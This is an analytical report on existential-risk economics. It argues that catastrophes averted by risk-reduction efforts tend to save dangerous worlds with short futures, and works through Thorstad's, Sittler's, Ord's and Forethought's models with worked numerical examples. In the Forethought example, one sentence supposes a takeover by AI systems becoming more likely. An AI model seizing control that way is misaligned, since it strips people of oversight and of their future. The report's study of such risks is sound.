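# Do averted catastrophes mostly save worlds that would end soon anyway?

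## What is being valued when a catastrophe is averted?

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. People who compare ways of doing good often value an effort to prevent one by multiplying the reduction in its probability by the expected size of the future. If that future is big enough, the result is enormous even if the effort barely reduces the probability. But an effort to prevent extinction changes the outcome only in worlds where humanity would otherwise have died out, and in those worlds, extinction avoided this century may well come in the next. The future of such a world would be much smaller than the expected future used in the calculation.

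The definition follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom and covers more than extinction. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, gives the example of a permanent global totalitarian regime, which would be an existential catastrophe even though people survive. Human extinction might not even count as one, since another species could build a civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years for which Earth stays habitable. Forethought thinks it more likely than not that this would happen, in *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025). Philosophers have not settled on one definition. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys several and asks, among other things, whether the loss that matters is one of expected value or of potential. The models of risk used here treat every existential catastrophe as extinction, after which nothing of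 value happens, as David Thorstad does in *High risk, low reward*.

Per-century risk (r) is the probability that humanity goes extinct during a century, given that it survives to the start of that century. If r stays at 10%, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving one century, an 81% chance of surviving two, and a 35% chance of surviving ten. A credence is the probability a person assigns to a hypothesis. Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability, so a 10% chance of a thousand good centuries and a 90% chance of none has an expected value of a hundred good centuries.

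### Why the size of the future counts

Thorstad begins with a comparison Derek Parfit made in 1984 between a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. With about eight billion people alive, the second war would kill some 80 million more than the first, which makes it about 1% worse if only the present population counts. Parfit thought it many times worse, because humanity could recover from the first war but not from the second.

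Totalist views explain the gap most directly. They hold that the value of an outcome is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives in it, so a good life ten thousand years from now adds as much as a good life today. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective*, a forum summary of a book chapter, separates this ethical claim from the empirical claim that usually accompanies it, that the vast majority of expected lives lie in the far future and are good. Someone could accept the ethical claim and doubt the empirical one. Much of what follows concerns the empirical claim, since the number of lives in the far future depends on whether anyone survives until then.

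A short manuscript by the researcher Thomas Sittler turns the totalist view into a formula. Sittler (2018), in *The expected value of the long-term future*, writes the expected value of the future as a sum over time periods:

V = Σ P(t) × N(t) × Q(t)

P(t) is the probability that humanity survives to period t, N(t) is the expected number of morally relevant beings alive then if it does, and Q(t) is the expected value of their lives. P(t) is the product (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − rₜ), where rᵢ is the risk in century i, so high risk in any century shrinks every later term in the sum.

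Extinction is terrible on other views besides totalism, and the argument about saved worlds has less force on some of them. Forethought discusses a version of utilitarianism on which total welfare adds value only up to a ceiling. If the ceiling is low, a future of a thousand centuries may be close to it, and a future of a million centuries is then hardly better. On such a view, it matters much less that a rescued world has a shorter future than most.

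### The product argument and the trivial model

The usual case for reducing existential risk takes the value of the future as one large number and multiplies. Forethought gives an exact version. Let P be the probability that no existential catastrophe happens and K the expected value of the future given that none does. Write P₀ and K₀ for these quantities if an effort is not made, and P₁ and K₁ if it is. The gain from the effort is then

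(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

The first term is the product argument, which multiplies the change in the probability of survival by the value of surviving. The second term is any change in how good the future is, given survival. People who use the product argument usually assume that an effort aimed purely at preventing extinction leaves the second term at zero. Bostrom drew a practical rule from this reasoning, called Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. His estimates of the size of the future are so large that they imply even a minute cut in risk outweighs saving a great many lives today.

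In informal discussion the argument often takes a cruder form, which Sittler, following the philosopher Toby Ord, calls the trivial model:

V = (1 − R) × A

Here A is the value of humanity reaching its full potential and R is the total risk of extinction before it does. If A is immense, that is enough to make a small cut in R worth a great deal. Sittler objects that nobody knows much about either number. The model also gives no value to partial success. A civilisation that lasts a thousand centuries and then dies out has presumably not reached its full potential, so it scores zero, the same as one that dies out tomorrow.

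The error that matters most for saved worlds is confusing R, the total risk humanity faces before it reaches safety, with r₁, the risk in the present century. An effort made now usually reduces only r₁ directly. Suppose that humanity faces ten centuries at 10% risk each and is perfectly safe afterwards. Its chance of surviving all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 34.9%, so R is about 65%. Cutting this century's risk from 10% to 9% raises the chance of survival to 0.91 × 0.9⁹, or about 35.3%. The gain is only about 0.4 percentage points because humanity must still survive the other nine centuries. Treating the one-point cut in r₁ as a one-point cut in R would overstate the benefit by a factor of about two and a half.

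That error arises even when the risk in every century is known exactly. In practice the risk is uncertain, which adds another problem.

### One world, several hypotheses

Nobody knows how dangerous the world is. The technologies that could end civilisation may be hard to build and easy to guard against, or they may be cheap to build and we have been lucky so far. A "type of world" is a hypothesis about how risky the world is, now and later. "Safe worlds" and "dangerous worlds" are shorthand for such hypotheses about the one actual world, not worlds that exist side by side. A person spreads credence across the types, so a stated risk of 20% this century can be an average of very different ones. Someone certain that the risk is 20% would give that figure, and so would someone who gives equal credence to a risk of 2% and a risk of 38%.

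Each type of world has a continuation value, which is the expected value of its future given that it survives this century. A type in which danger persists has a low continuation value, because its survivors soon face the same risk again.

An effort averts extinction when humanity survives with it and would have died out without it. Suppose that the risk of extinction this century is 10%, and that an effort cuts it to 9% and never backfires. Then, out of a hundred equally likely histories of the century, humanity survives in ninety whether or not anyone makes the effort, dies out in nine regardless, and survives in one because of the effort. The whole value of the effort lies in the future of that one history, even if nobody ever finds out which history is the actual one.

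"The value of the future" can mean any of three averages. The unconditional mean is the future's expected value as of today, including the chance of extinction this century. The surviving-world mean is the expected continuation value given only that humanity survives the century. The saved-world mean is the expected continuation value given that humanity survives because of the effort in question. Writers seldom need to say which they mean, but Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* specifies that the phrase takes human survival for granted. That convention is sensible for asking whether humanity's continued existence is a good thing, but it gives the wrong average for valuing a rescue unless the rescued worlds happen to resemble the other surviving worlds.

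### Trammell's question

The general point dates from Philip Trammell's forum post *Which World Gets Saved* (November 2018). The post argued that the future may be valuable on average but much less valuable given that "we marginally averted a given x-risk" (existential risk). Trammell illustrated this with wars and asteroids, which may threaten different kinds of world. He wrote that he had shared the idea with Ord and William MacAskill, the Oxford philosophers who coined the word "longtermism", and that both said they had not thought of it and found it a good point.

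A month later a reader asked whether Trammell meant something like a civilisation that barely survives a pandemic and then stalls in chaos. Trammell agreed that this was an extreme case. Bunkers stocked with food save the world only after bombs have destroyed most of it, and the aftermath is unlikely to go well. But his claim also covers prevention efforts that stop any bomb from falling. Such an effort saves the world only if nuclear disaster would have come "but for your efforts", and in that case we probably live in a world more prone to nuclear disaster than we had supposed.

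Seven years later, Forethought gave a numerical example of this, concerning how good the future is rather than how long it lasts. The world is either well run or badly run, with 50% credence in each. If it survives, a well-run world attains 19% of the value of the best feasible future and a badly run one attains 1%, so the unweighted average is 10%. The risk of catastrophe this century is 2% in the well-run world and 38% in the badly run one. Suppose a catastrophe would have happened without a successful intervention. Because catastrophe is 19 times more likely in the badly run world, credence in that world rises from 50% to 95%, and the expected value of what was saved is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%.

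Forethought compares this 1.9% with the 10% and finds a fivefold drop. Well-run worlds are also likelier to survive, so weighting each state by its chance of survival gives a surviving-world mean of about 12%, more than six times the saved-world mean. Halving the risk in both states would raise the overall chance of survival from 80% to 90%. By the product argument, this is worth a tenth of 12%, or 1.2% of the best feasible value, but the true gain is a tenth of 1.9%, or 0.19%. The second term of the formula in Forethought's later paper accounts for the difference. Halving the risk makes neither type of world worse, but a larger share of the surviving worlds are then badly run, which lowers the average.

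The size of the drop depends on the assumption that the effort reduces risk in proportion to the risk it meets. If the effort instead removed exactly one percentage point of risk in either state, the credences would stay at 50% each and the saved-world mean would stay at 10%. There could also be a rise instead of a drop. In Forethought's example, if a given amount of computation can yield far more capability than anyone now knows how to get from it, then a takeover by AI systems is more likely, and a surviving civilisation could also produce more value. Averting a takeover would then be evidence of an unusually valuable future. Forethought thinks this consideration is the weaker of the two, mainly because the correlations it needs are uncertain, but concedes that the matter is debatable.

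One early reader of Trammell's post doubted that any of this would matter much, reasoning that very general considerations, such as agents' tendency to seek what makes them happier, settle the long-run value of the world. That may be a fair reply about how good the rescued world will be, but it does little to settle how long that world will last, which depends on the same kind of risk that made the rescue necessary. Lukas Gloor, commenting in 2022, wondered whether there was something "a bit fishy" in attending only to the worlds where one's contribution is pivotal. The suspicion is understandable, but ordinary expected value already works this way, because an effort adds no value in worlds where it changes nothing.

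From here on, this report covers how many centuries a saved world has ahead of it and how many people live in them. It discusses quality of life only where an example needs it, as Forethought's does. How long a saved world lasts depends heavily on whether the danger that made the rescue necessary continues afterwards. According to the time of perils hypothesis, risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives a limited period. Thorstad takes the name from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined civilisations on many planets acquiring the power to destroy themselves, with some learning to limit its use and others perishing.

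## What is averting a catastrophe worth if the risk never falls?

Suppose we know the per-century risk and it never changes. Few people believe this about the real world, but the case has an exact solution, and it shows how a short future limits the value of averting a catastrophe even when we know the risk.

Ord (2014) introduced a model of this kind in *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction* and found that reducing existential risk has large but not overwhelming value. Sittler built on Ord's work in the 2018 manuscript, and Thorstad then extended it. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, the working paper that later became *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad (2022) credits the model to Ord and to Thomas Adamczewski, another name Sittler has used. Ord does not predict that risk will stay constant. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*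 (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he puts this century's risk at about one in six and says that humanity could not survive many centuries at that level.

### The constant-risk model

The model assumes that every century humanity survives has the same value v, and that the risk in every century is the same r. A century counts only if humanity reaches the end of it, so the present century contributes v with probability 1 − r, the next contributes v with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the world is

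V = v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r

If humanity survives this century, which has probability 1 − r, it gains the century's value, v, and again has a future with expected value V ahead of it. So V = (1 − r)(v + V), which gives V = v(1 − r)/r. At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries, and at 0.1% it is worth 999.

By the same reasoning, surviving this century is worth v plus the continuation value V, or v/r in total. That is the value of five centuries at 20% risk per century and fifty at 2%, counting the present one. An effort that lowers the probability of extinction this century, but leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged, is worth the drop in probability multiplied by v/r.

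A proportional reduction by a fraction f takes this century's risk from r to (1 − f)r. The probability of catastrophe drops by fr, so the reduction is worth fr × v/r = fv, which does not depend on r. An absolute reduction takes the risk from r to r − f, where f is now an amount of probability and cannot exceed r. It is worth fv/r, which is larger when the risk is lower.

Halving a 20% risk this century removes ten percentage points, and the survivors can expect five centuries, so the gain is 0.1 × 5v, or half a century's value. Halving a 2% risk removes only one point, but the survivors can expect fifty centuries, so the gain is 0.01 × 50v, which is again half a century's value. Removing all of this century's risk is worth exactly v at any level of risk, because humanity would be certain of one century and then face the same prospects as it does today, raising the world's value from V to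 v + V.

Percentage-point and proportional cuts in risk are easy to confuse. Sittler writes at one point that halving a 1% risk would add fifty centuries to the expected length of civilisation. A gain that large would take a cut of fifty percentage points, but the whole risk is only one percentage point. Halving the risk adds half a century, which is the figure Sittler reaches shortly afterwards for a proportional cut. He attributes the difference between the two figures to diminishing returns, but it comes entirely from this error.

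A century of human life is still worth a great deal. If v is the value of a century of the world as it is now, cutting this century's risk by 1% of its level is worth a year of life for everyone alive. But the model doesn't support the idea that a tiny cut outweighs everything else. Thorstad considers an action that cuts the risk by one trillionth. With eight billion people alive, that is worth about ten months of one person's life, and lifting several people out of poverty may well be worth more.

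In this model, the worlds that an effort saves have the same expected future as those that survive anyway, because every surviving world faces the same r. The product argument therefore gives the right answer if it takes the size of the future to be v/r. It goes wrong here only if someone combines a high estimate of the risk with a future of millions of centuries. Once r is uncertain, the expected future of the saved worlds can differ from that of the worlds that survive anyway.

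### Is a proportional cut the fair comparison?

Thorstad uses "existential risk pessimism" for the view that the risk this century is very high, and takes 20% as his example. Participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a similar figure, a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by 2100. In the constant-risk model, pessimism makes no difference to the value of a proportional reduction in risk and lowers the value of an absolute one, even though people usually have more reason to deal with a likely threat than an unlikely one. Cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worth 0.5v if the risk is 0.2%, but only 0.005v if it is 20%.

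Ord prefers the proportional comparison because the last points of risk are probably the hardest to remove. When the risk is 20%, there may be many untaken precautions that would each lower it by about a point. At 1%, removing a whole point means removing every remaining danger. Ord suggests that halving the risk is about equally difficult wherever it starts. A large cut might also require humanity to give up new technologies or accept much stricter surveillance, so he thinks that half a century of expected civilisation is in proportion to the difficulty of achieving it. In his view, either there is not much future to save or we cannot do much to save it, with "no sweet spot between these extremes". Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, drops most of the model's other assumptions but keeps the assumption of proportional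 cuts as realistic.

Engineering offers some support for Ord's assumption. A commenter on the forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* observed that, in computing, each added unit of resources can roughly halve the probability of error. This works when the safeguards fail independently. Ten backups give much less protection against a danger that can defeat all of them at once, as a hostile and capable adversary might.

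Efforts to reduce risk may have diminishing returns, which may not be obvious from the formula fv. A reader of Sittler's draft pointed out that if each unit of f takes the same effort, removing the second half of the risk is as easy as removing the first, which is not what Ord proposed. If each halving takes the same effort, the first is worth 0.5v, the second 0.25v and the third 0.125v. The total approaches v, the value of one century, without reaching it.

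Ord's assumption that halving the risk is equally hard from any starting point is an empirical claim, and it could be wrong in either direction. Thorstad notes that getting from 20% to 10% may be harder than getting from 2% to 1%. This seems plausible if the higher figure reflects more sources of danger, because a project that blocks one of them removes a smaller share of the total. Pessimism about the risk would then lower the project's value. But if the risk is high because people have neglected cheap precautions, a given budget could remove a larger share of it, and pessimism would raise the project's value. Ord's assumption lies between these cases and is a sensible default when we know nothing about where the risk comes from, but it is a weak basis for judging a particular project.

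### If later centuries are worth more

Future centuries may hold more people, living longer and better lives, so a constant v could understate the value of surviving. Thorstad considers growth in which the Nth century from now is worth N times v (linear), N² times v (quadratic) or N³ times v (cubic). As before, the gain is the drop in probability multiplied by the value of surviving. With linear growth and a risk of 20%, survival is worth v/r², or 25v. Cutting the risk by a tenth lowers it by two percentage points, so the gain is 0.02 × 25v, or 0.5v.

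The table gives Thorstad's results for a 10% proportional cut in this century's risk, with the constant case added for comparison.

| Growth in the value of a century | Value of a proportional cut f | 10% cut at r = 20% | 10% cut at r = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | fv | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | fv/r | 0.5v | 50v |
| Quadratic | fv(2 − r)/r² | 4.5v | 49,950v |
| Cubic | fv(r² − 6r + 6)/r³ | 60.5v | about 75,000,000v |

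Growth raises the value of the cut at both levels of risk, but far more at the lower one. The optimist's figure is a hundred times the pessimist's under linear growth, about 11,000 times under quadratic growth and more than a million times under cubic growth. Faster growth puts more of the value into distant centuries, which we are unlikely to reach if the risk is high. This gap is Thorstad's best evidence that pessimism weakens the case for reducing risk, because it holds even for proportional cuts.

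Under cubic growth, a 10% cut in risk is still worth 60.5v to the pessimist, or about sixty centuries of value, which might reasonably seem excellent, but Thorstad doubts the growth. The usual justification for cubic growth is that humanity will spread through space in every direction at a fixed speed, and in the table, this growth starts immediately. At a risk of 20% per century, humanity has only about an 11% chance of surviving ten centuries, so an expansion that begins then adds much less value. Thorstad also cites demographic models that project a shrinking population.

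Exponential growth can overturn the result. If the value of a century grows by a fraction w each century, each century's expected contribution is (1 + w)(1 − r) times the previous one's. When that product is one or more, the contributions never shrink and the total is infinite. Thorstad rejects indefinite exponential growth as implausible. If income per person started at $12,000 and grew at 2.1% a year, it would exceed 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries.

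Exponential growth for a limited time is easier to believe. Sittler calculates that at a risk of 10% per century, population growth of about 11% per century would offset the danger. The population would grow about 4.9-fold over fifteen centuries, to a size he thinks Earth alone might sustain. His general formula implies that halving this century's risk would then add the equivalent of about 0.8 of a century at today's population over that period, roughly twice the gain without growth. Sittler prints a figure ten times as high because he left out a factor of r. The corrected example only weakly supports his claim that reducing extinction risk could be a top priority even without space settlement.

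### If the effect lasts more or less than a century

The one-century cap assumes that an effort reduces risk for only one century. Ord thinks some efforts reduce it for longer, since lessons from nuclear arms control might carry over to other weapons, and stable institutions could deal with new dangers as they arise. But by the same reasoning that gives the one-century cap, removing all risk for N centuries is worth only N centuries. Thorstad thinks an institution might plausibly last for several centuries, but doubts that anything founded today will still be reducing risk millions of years from now.

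Even a permanent reduction can be worth little. If an effort cuts the risk by a fraction f in every century, its value is

f/(1 − f) × v/r

Cutting the risk in every century by 10%, from 20% to 18%, raises the world's value from 4v to about 4.56v, a gain of five-ninths of a century's value. A permanent 90% cut, to 2%, is worth 45 centuries. If the risk started at 0.2%, a permanent 10% cut would be worth about 56 centuries, so pessimism about the risk lowers the value of a cut here too.

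Pessimism about risk lowers the value of a cut when the size of the cut is held fixed. Harris points out in *Summary*, a short account of Thorstad's paper, that permanently reducing risk to a particular level has nearly the same value wherever it started. Bringing the risk down to 0.1% for good is worth 995 centuries if it starts at 20%, and 950 if it starts at 2%, so pessimism slightly raises the value of reaching that level. But the pessimist has to reduce the risk much further to get there, and Thorstad knows of no proposal that would eliminate the risk for all time.

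Many efforts to reduce extinction risk last much less than a century, so a model that counts only in whole centuries cannot represent them. Muñoz Morán uses years instead. This change alone makes little difference. An annual risk of 0.22% compounds to 20% over a century. Cutting that risk by a small fraction f for a hundred years is worth about 90f years, compared with 100f in the original model. The value is slightly lower because humanity may escape extinction in one year and die out later in the same century.

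The length of the effect matters much more. Muñoz Morán calculates the value of cutting the risk by 0.01% of its level for various periods, assuming constant risk and constant value. A cut that lasts one year is worth a little under an hour of life for the whole world. A 50-year cut is worth 1.7 days, a 500-year cut 11 days, and a 2,000-year cut 16 days. The 2,000-year cut lasts forty times as long as the 50-year cut but is worth only about nine times as much, because humanity would probably be extinct for most of that time. Muñoz Morán suspects that few effects last longer than 50 years, because political and technological change tends to blunt them and someone else would often have taken a similar step a little later. If that is right, the one-century assumption overstates the value of most efforts.

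Thorstad's conclusion about pessimism depends most on the assumption that the risk is the same now and later. Sittler allows the two to differ, and then the value of removing a percentage point of this century's risk depends only on the risk in later centuries, which determines how long the survivors last. If the risk is 20% in every century, halving this century's risk is worth half a century. If it is 20% now and 2% in every later century, the same halving is worth five centuries, ten times as much as when the risk is 2% throughout. Pessimism therefore raises the value of a proportional cut if it is only about this century, but lowers it if it is about later ones.

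## Why might the worlds that are saved have shorter futures than average?

If we knew the per-century risk, we could value an effort by multiplying the drop in the probability of extinction by the value of surviving. We don't know it, so we have to do this for each type of world and then average the results over our credences. People who use the product argument instead average the drop in probability and the value of surviving separately, then multiply the two averages. Both methods give the same answer if the effort removes the same amount of risk in every type of world. But multiplying the averages gives too high a figure if the effort removes the most risk in dangerous worlds and those worlds have short futures.

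### The missing term

Let d be the amount by which an effort cuts the probability of extinction this century in a given type of world, and let V be the continuation value there. Averting extinction secures the present century as well as the later ones, so from here on V includes both. In a type with constant risk r, V is v/r. The effort is worth dV in that type, provided that it doesn't also change what happens after this century. Write E[…] for an average over the types, weighted by credence. The value of the effort is then

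E[dV] = E[d] × E[V] + Cov(d, V)

The last term is the covariance of d and V, which is the average of (d − E[d]) × (V − E[V]). It is negative if the effort tends to reduce risk most where the future is worth least, positive if the opposite holds, and zero if there is no such tendency. The equation follows from the definition of covariance, so it holds for any catastrophe and any pattern of risk over time. Multiplying the average drop in risk by the average value of surviving leaves out the covariance.

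The saved-world mean is E[dV] divided by E[d]. It is the only mean that always gives the value of the effort when multiplied by the average drop in risk. Each type of world counts towards it in proportion to our credence in that type times d. This weighting is the mathematics behind Trammell's remark that averting a catastrophe is evidence about the kind of world we live in. We don't have to wait for that evidence, because E[dV] already includes the same weights and we can calculate it before deciding whether to make the effort.

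### Surviving compared with being saved

The three means are now easy to write down:

- unconditional mean = E[(1 − r)V]
- surviving-world mean = E[(1 − r)V] / E[1 − r]
- saved-world mean = E[dV] / E[d]

The surviving-world mean gives extra weight to safe types, while the saved-world mean gives extra weight to dangerous ones. The second effect is usually much stronger. A world with a 0.1% risk is only about 1.25 times as likely to survive the century as a world with a 20% risk, but the riskier world is 200 times as likely to need rescuing.

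In a hypothetical example, the risk stays at one of those two levels forever, with equal credence in each. The arithmetic does not come from a published source.

| | Dangerous type | Safe type |
|---|---|---|
| Risk per century | 20% | 0.1% |
| Continuation value | 5 centuries | 1,000 centuries |
| Credence today | 50% | 50% |
| Credence given survival | 44.5% | 55.5% |
| Credence given a rescue by a proportional cut | 99.5% | 0.5% |

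The unconditional mean is 501.5 centuries and the surviving-world mean is about 557. A proportional cut is worth fv in both types and removes fE[r] of risk on average, so the saved-world mean is v/E[r]. The average risk is 10.05%, which makes the saved-world mean about 10 centuries. (If the effort instead removed the same number of percentage points in both types, the saved-world mean would be 502.5.)

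Now suppose the effort cuts the risk by a tenth. It removes two percentage points in the dangerous type and a hundredth of a point in the safe type, for an average of 1.005 points. Multiplying this average by the surviving-world mean gives 5.6 centuries. But the effort is worth 0.02 × 5 centuries if the world is dangerous and 0.0001 × 1,000 centuries if it is safe, which is a tenth of a century either way. The usual product therefore overstates the gain by a factor of about 56.

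A commenter on Thorstad's forum post, relaying a friend's point, described this mistake as borrowing the risk reduction from permanently vulnerable worlds, where there is plenty of risk to remove, and the valuable future from permanently invulnerable ones. No world has both the large reduction and the large future. In the example, the two-point reduction comes with a future of five centuries, while the future of a thousand centuries comes with a reduction of a hundredth of a point.

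The size of the error depends on how unsure we are. In this table, the two types stay the same and only the credence in the dangerous one changes.

| Credence in the dangerous type | Average risk | Surviving-world mean | Saved-world mean | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 992 centuries | 334 centuries | 3 times |
| 10% | 2.1% | 919 | 48 | 19 times |
| 50% | 10.05% | 557 | 10 | 56 times |
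| 90% | 18.0% | 126 | 5.6 | 23 times |
| 99% | 19.8% | 17 | 5.05 | 3.4 times |

Someone certain of either type would make no error, and the error is largest when credence is split almost evenly between the two. But even a 1% credence in the dangerous type makes the usual product three times too high, because most of the risk that the effort removes is then in a type we think very unlikely. The true value of cutting the risk by a tenth is a tenth of a century in every row.

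### An identity that averages break

The error can slip in even when someone starts from a correct formula. Thorstad reports one from the mathematician David Holmes. If the world as it stands today has value V[W], and an effort cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, the effort is worth

V[W] × fr/(1 − r)

The world's value today is the probability of surviving this century, 1 − r, times the value of surviving it. The effort raises that probability by fr but doesn't change the value of surviving. *High risk, low reward* includes a proof for the case of cubic growth, but the same reasoning works for any pattern of later risk and growth, as long as the effort affects only this century.

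At a risk of 20%, a 10% cut is therefore worth one fortieth of the value of the world. Thorstad concludes that reducing risk can't have astronomical value unless the world itself does. That is right, but when the risk is uncertain, the world can have astronomical value even if reducing risk doesn't. In the two-type example, the world is worth 501.5 centuries on average and the average risk is 10.05%. Putting those averages into Holmes's formula gives 5.6 centuries for a 10% cut, the same inflated figure as before. The formula holds within each type, so it has to be applied to each type before averaging. The world's expected value is large, but the cut is worth only about one part in 5,000 of it.

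The value of averting extinction depends on which futures become more likely instead. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, a forum post, models the value of the future as a probability distribution from 1 to 10⁴⁰ human lives, with equal probability for each tenfold step and early extinction at the bottom. The post argues that reducing near-term risk clearly makes the nearly worthless futures less likely, but that we need a further assumption to conclude that the expected value of the future rises in the same proportion.

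Almost all the value depends on the further assumption. The mean of that distribution is about 10³⁸ lives. If an effort moves one percentage point of probability from early extinction to the other futures, in proportion to their present probabilities, it adds about 10³⁶ lives. If the whole percentage point goes to futures of a trillion lives, it adds 10¹⁰. The probability of extinction could fall by the same amount in both cases. We can't tell from the post's distribution which case is closer to the truth, because that depends on what the worlds that were about to end have in common with the worlds that last.

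Demographers have long dealt with a version of this question. A life table lists death rates by age, which can be used to calculate the average number of years left to people who reach, say, sixty. A treatment that prevents a death at sixty may add more or fewer years than that average. Vaupel notes in *How Change in Age-Specific Mortality Affects Life Expectancy* that in a mixed population, those who die at some age might, if saved, have had a different life expectancy from those who live. *Lifesaving, lifetimes and lifetables* applies the point to models in which people differ in frailty, whether inborn or acquired. If a disease kills mostly frail people, its survivors' average remaining life is too high an estimate for the people a cure would save.

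The parallel with demography supports the mathematics more than any particular size of correction. Demographers can estimate how frailty varies because they observe many deaths and survivors. There is only one human civilisation, so we can only assign subjective probabilities to how risk varies across types of world.

### A cap of one century, whatever the credences

With constant risk, there is a limit to the value of reducing this century's risk that doesn't depend on knowing what the risk is. An effort can't remove more risk than there is, so d is at most r in every type of world. The continuation value is v/r. Therefore

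dV ≤ r × v/r = v

No type contributes more than v, so the average over types can't exceed v. This holds whether there are two types or credence is spread continuously over every possible risk. It also holds for any effort confined to this century, however its effect varies between types. Cutting the risk by the same fraction f in every type is worth exactly fv.

Uncertainty about a constant risk therefore doesn't change the value of a proportional cut, but it does change the expected size of the future, often enormously, and so changes the product argument's answer.

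The cap holds even on a very hopeful view of the future. Sittler quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to put the probability that humanity lasts a billion years below 1%. A 3% credence that the risk is one in ten million in every century is enough to reach 1%, since humanity would then have about a 37% chance of lasting that long. That credence alone adds 300,000 centuries to the average continuation value. But removing all of this century's risk would still be worth one century, because worlds with such long futures have almost no risk to remove.

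The expected future can even be infinite. In *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, a forum discussion of Muñoz Morán's report, one commenter compares the situation to a St Petersburg game, a gamble in which every possible prize is finite but the average prize is not. This can happen if we give enough credence to lower and lower levels of risk. For example, suppose we give credence 1/2 to a risk of 1/2, 1/4 to a risk of 1/4, 1/8 to a risk of 1/8, and so on. Each level of risk adds one century to the average continuation value (half of two centuries, a quarter of four, an eighth of eight), and there are infinitely many levels, so the average is infinite. The average risk is 1/3, and the worlds saved by a proportional cut have a mean future of only three centuries. The usual product therefore gives any reduction in risk infinite value, although halving the risk is worth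 only half a century.

The commenter concludes that only an overconfident person could avoid infinite expected values. That may be true of the value of the future, but it doesn't follow for the value of reducing risk. However, the cap applies only if the risk we reduce now is the same as the risk our descendants will face, and the commenter was discussing the long-run risk after a dangerous period has ended.

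The cap also depends on the effect ending with this century. An effort that removes risk for N centuries is worth at most N centuries at every level of constant risk, so the limit holds whatever the credences. A permanent proportional cut has no such limit. Its value is inversely proportional to the risk, so its average value comes mostly from the safe types. Cutting the risk by a tenth in every century is worth about 0.6 of a century in the dangerous type and 111 centuries in the safe one. The average is about 56 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century for a cut that lasts only for this century. Uncertainty about the risk is therefore a reason to prefer lasting efforts, if there are any.

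### The odds rule when value grows

In the two-type example, the dangerous and safe types contribute equally to the value of a proportional cut only because every century is assumed to be equally valuable. If later centuries are worth more than earlier ones, long futures gain far more than short ones, and nearly all the value may lie in a single safe type. In that case, a simple rule gives the size of the error.

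The odds of extinction are the probability of dying out divided by the probability of surviving, so a risk of 20% means odds of 0.25. Let a be the average risk over all types, and let the type that contains nearly all the value have credence p, risk s and continuation value V. A proportional cut f is worth about p × fsV. The surviving-world mean is about p(1 − s)V/(1 − a), and the usual product multiplies it by the average drop in risk, fa. Dividing this product by the true value gives the overstatement:

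[a/(1 − a)] / [s/(1 − s)]

This is the odds of extinction at the average risk, divided by the odds of extinction in the valuable type. The value of the future and the size of the cut both cancel. Credence in the valuable type matters only because it affects the average risk. We can therefore use the rule without knowing how many people will ever live, which is the number on which estimates of the long-term future differ most.

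Under linear growth, surviving this century is worth 25v in the dangerous type and a million v in the safe one. The mean is about 555,000v for surviving worlds and 5,000v for saved worlds, so the usual product overstates the gain by a factor of about 111. The rule gives almost the same factor, 111.6, which is the ratio of the odds at the average risk of 10.05% (0.1117) to the odds at 0.1% (0.001001). The small difference arises because the dangerous type still contributes half a per cent of the gain. With constant value it contributes half the gain, so the overstatement there was a factor of only about 56.

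Reducing risk can still be very valuable after a correction by a factor of 111, because the uncorrected value is large. In the example, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth about 50v under linear growth, compared with about 5,600v by the usual product. Under quadratic growth, it is worth about 100,000v, compared with about eleven million v. Someone who believed in quadratic growth could accept the whole correction and still think that reducing risk was the best thing anyone could do.

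When a is small, the correction roughly divides the product by a/s. If value is constant, the value of surviving in the safe type is proportional to 1/s, so the correction cancels the whole advantage of a long future. If value grows linearly, the value of surviving is proportional to 1/s², so part of the advantage remains. How much the argument about saved worlds weakens the case for reducing risk thus depends on both how fast value grows and how risk varies.

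Correcting for danger by pretending we know the risk is the opposite mistake. If we were certain that the risk was 10.05% per century, a 10% cut under linear growth would be worth only about one v, a fiftieth of its value when we are unsure whether the risk is 20% or 0.1%. A small chance that the world is very safe does make reducing risk more valuable when value grows. The usual product is wrong because it multiplies the value of a very safe world's future by the risk reduction available in an average world, which is a hundred times the reduction available in a very safe one.

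### When large populations go with low risk

So far the types have differed only in risk, but they may also differ in how many people live in each century. Sittler's formula for the value of the future assumes that population and risk are roughly independent. He thinks this is generally reasonable, except in the case of space settlement. If humanity spreads to many star systems, they may become what he calls "risk-independent islands", where a disaster in one leaves the others unharmed. Only a danger that could reach the whole settled region would then threaten extinction. Population would therefore be larger when risk is lower, and the future would be worth more than the formula implies.

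*Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?* includes a rough formula for how risk falls as a civilisation spreads to more planets. If a civilisation on one planet has a risk a of perishing each century, a civilisation on p planets has a risk of a(1 − b)ᵖ⁻¹, where b reflects how independent the planets are. If a is 20% and b is one half, ten planets have a risk of about 0.04%. If that risk stays constant, their expected future is 2,560 centuries, compared with five for one planet. If each planet also has as many people as Earth, the future of the ten is worth 5,120 times as much, although the population is only ten times as large. The proposal limits b to at most one half, which is too cautious, because ten planets with fully independent 20% risks would all perish about one time in ten million.

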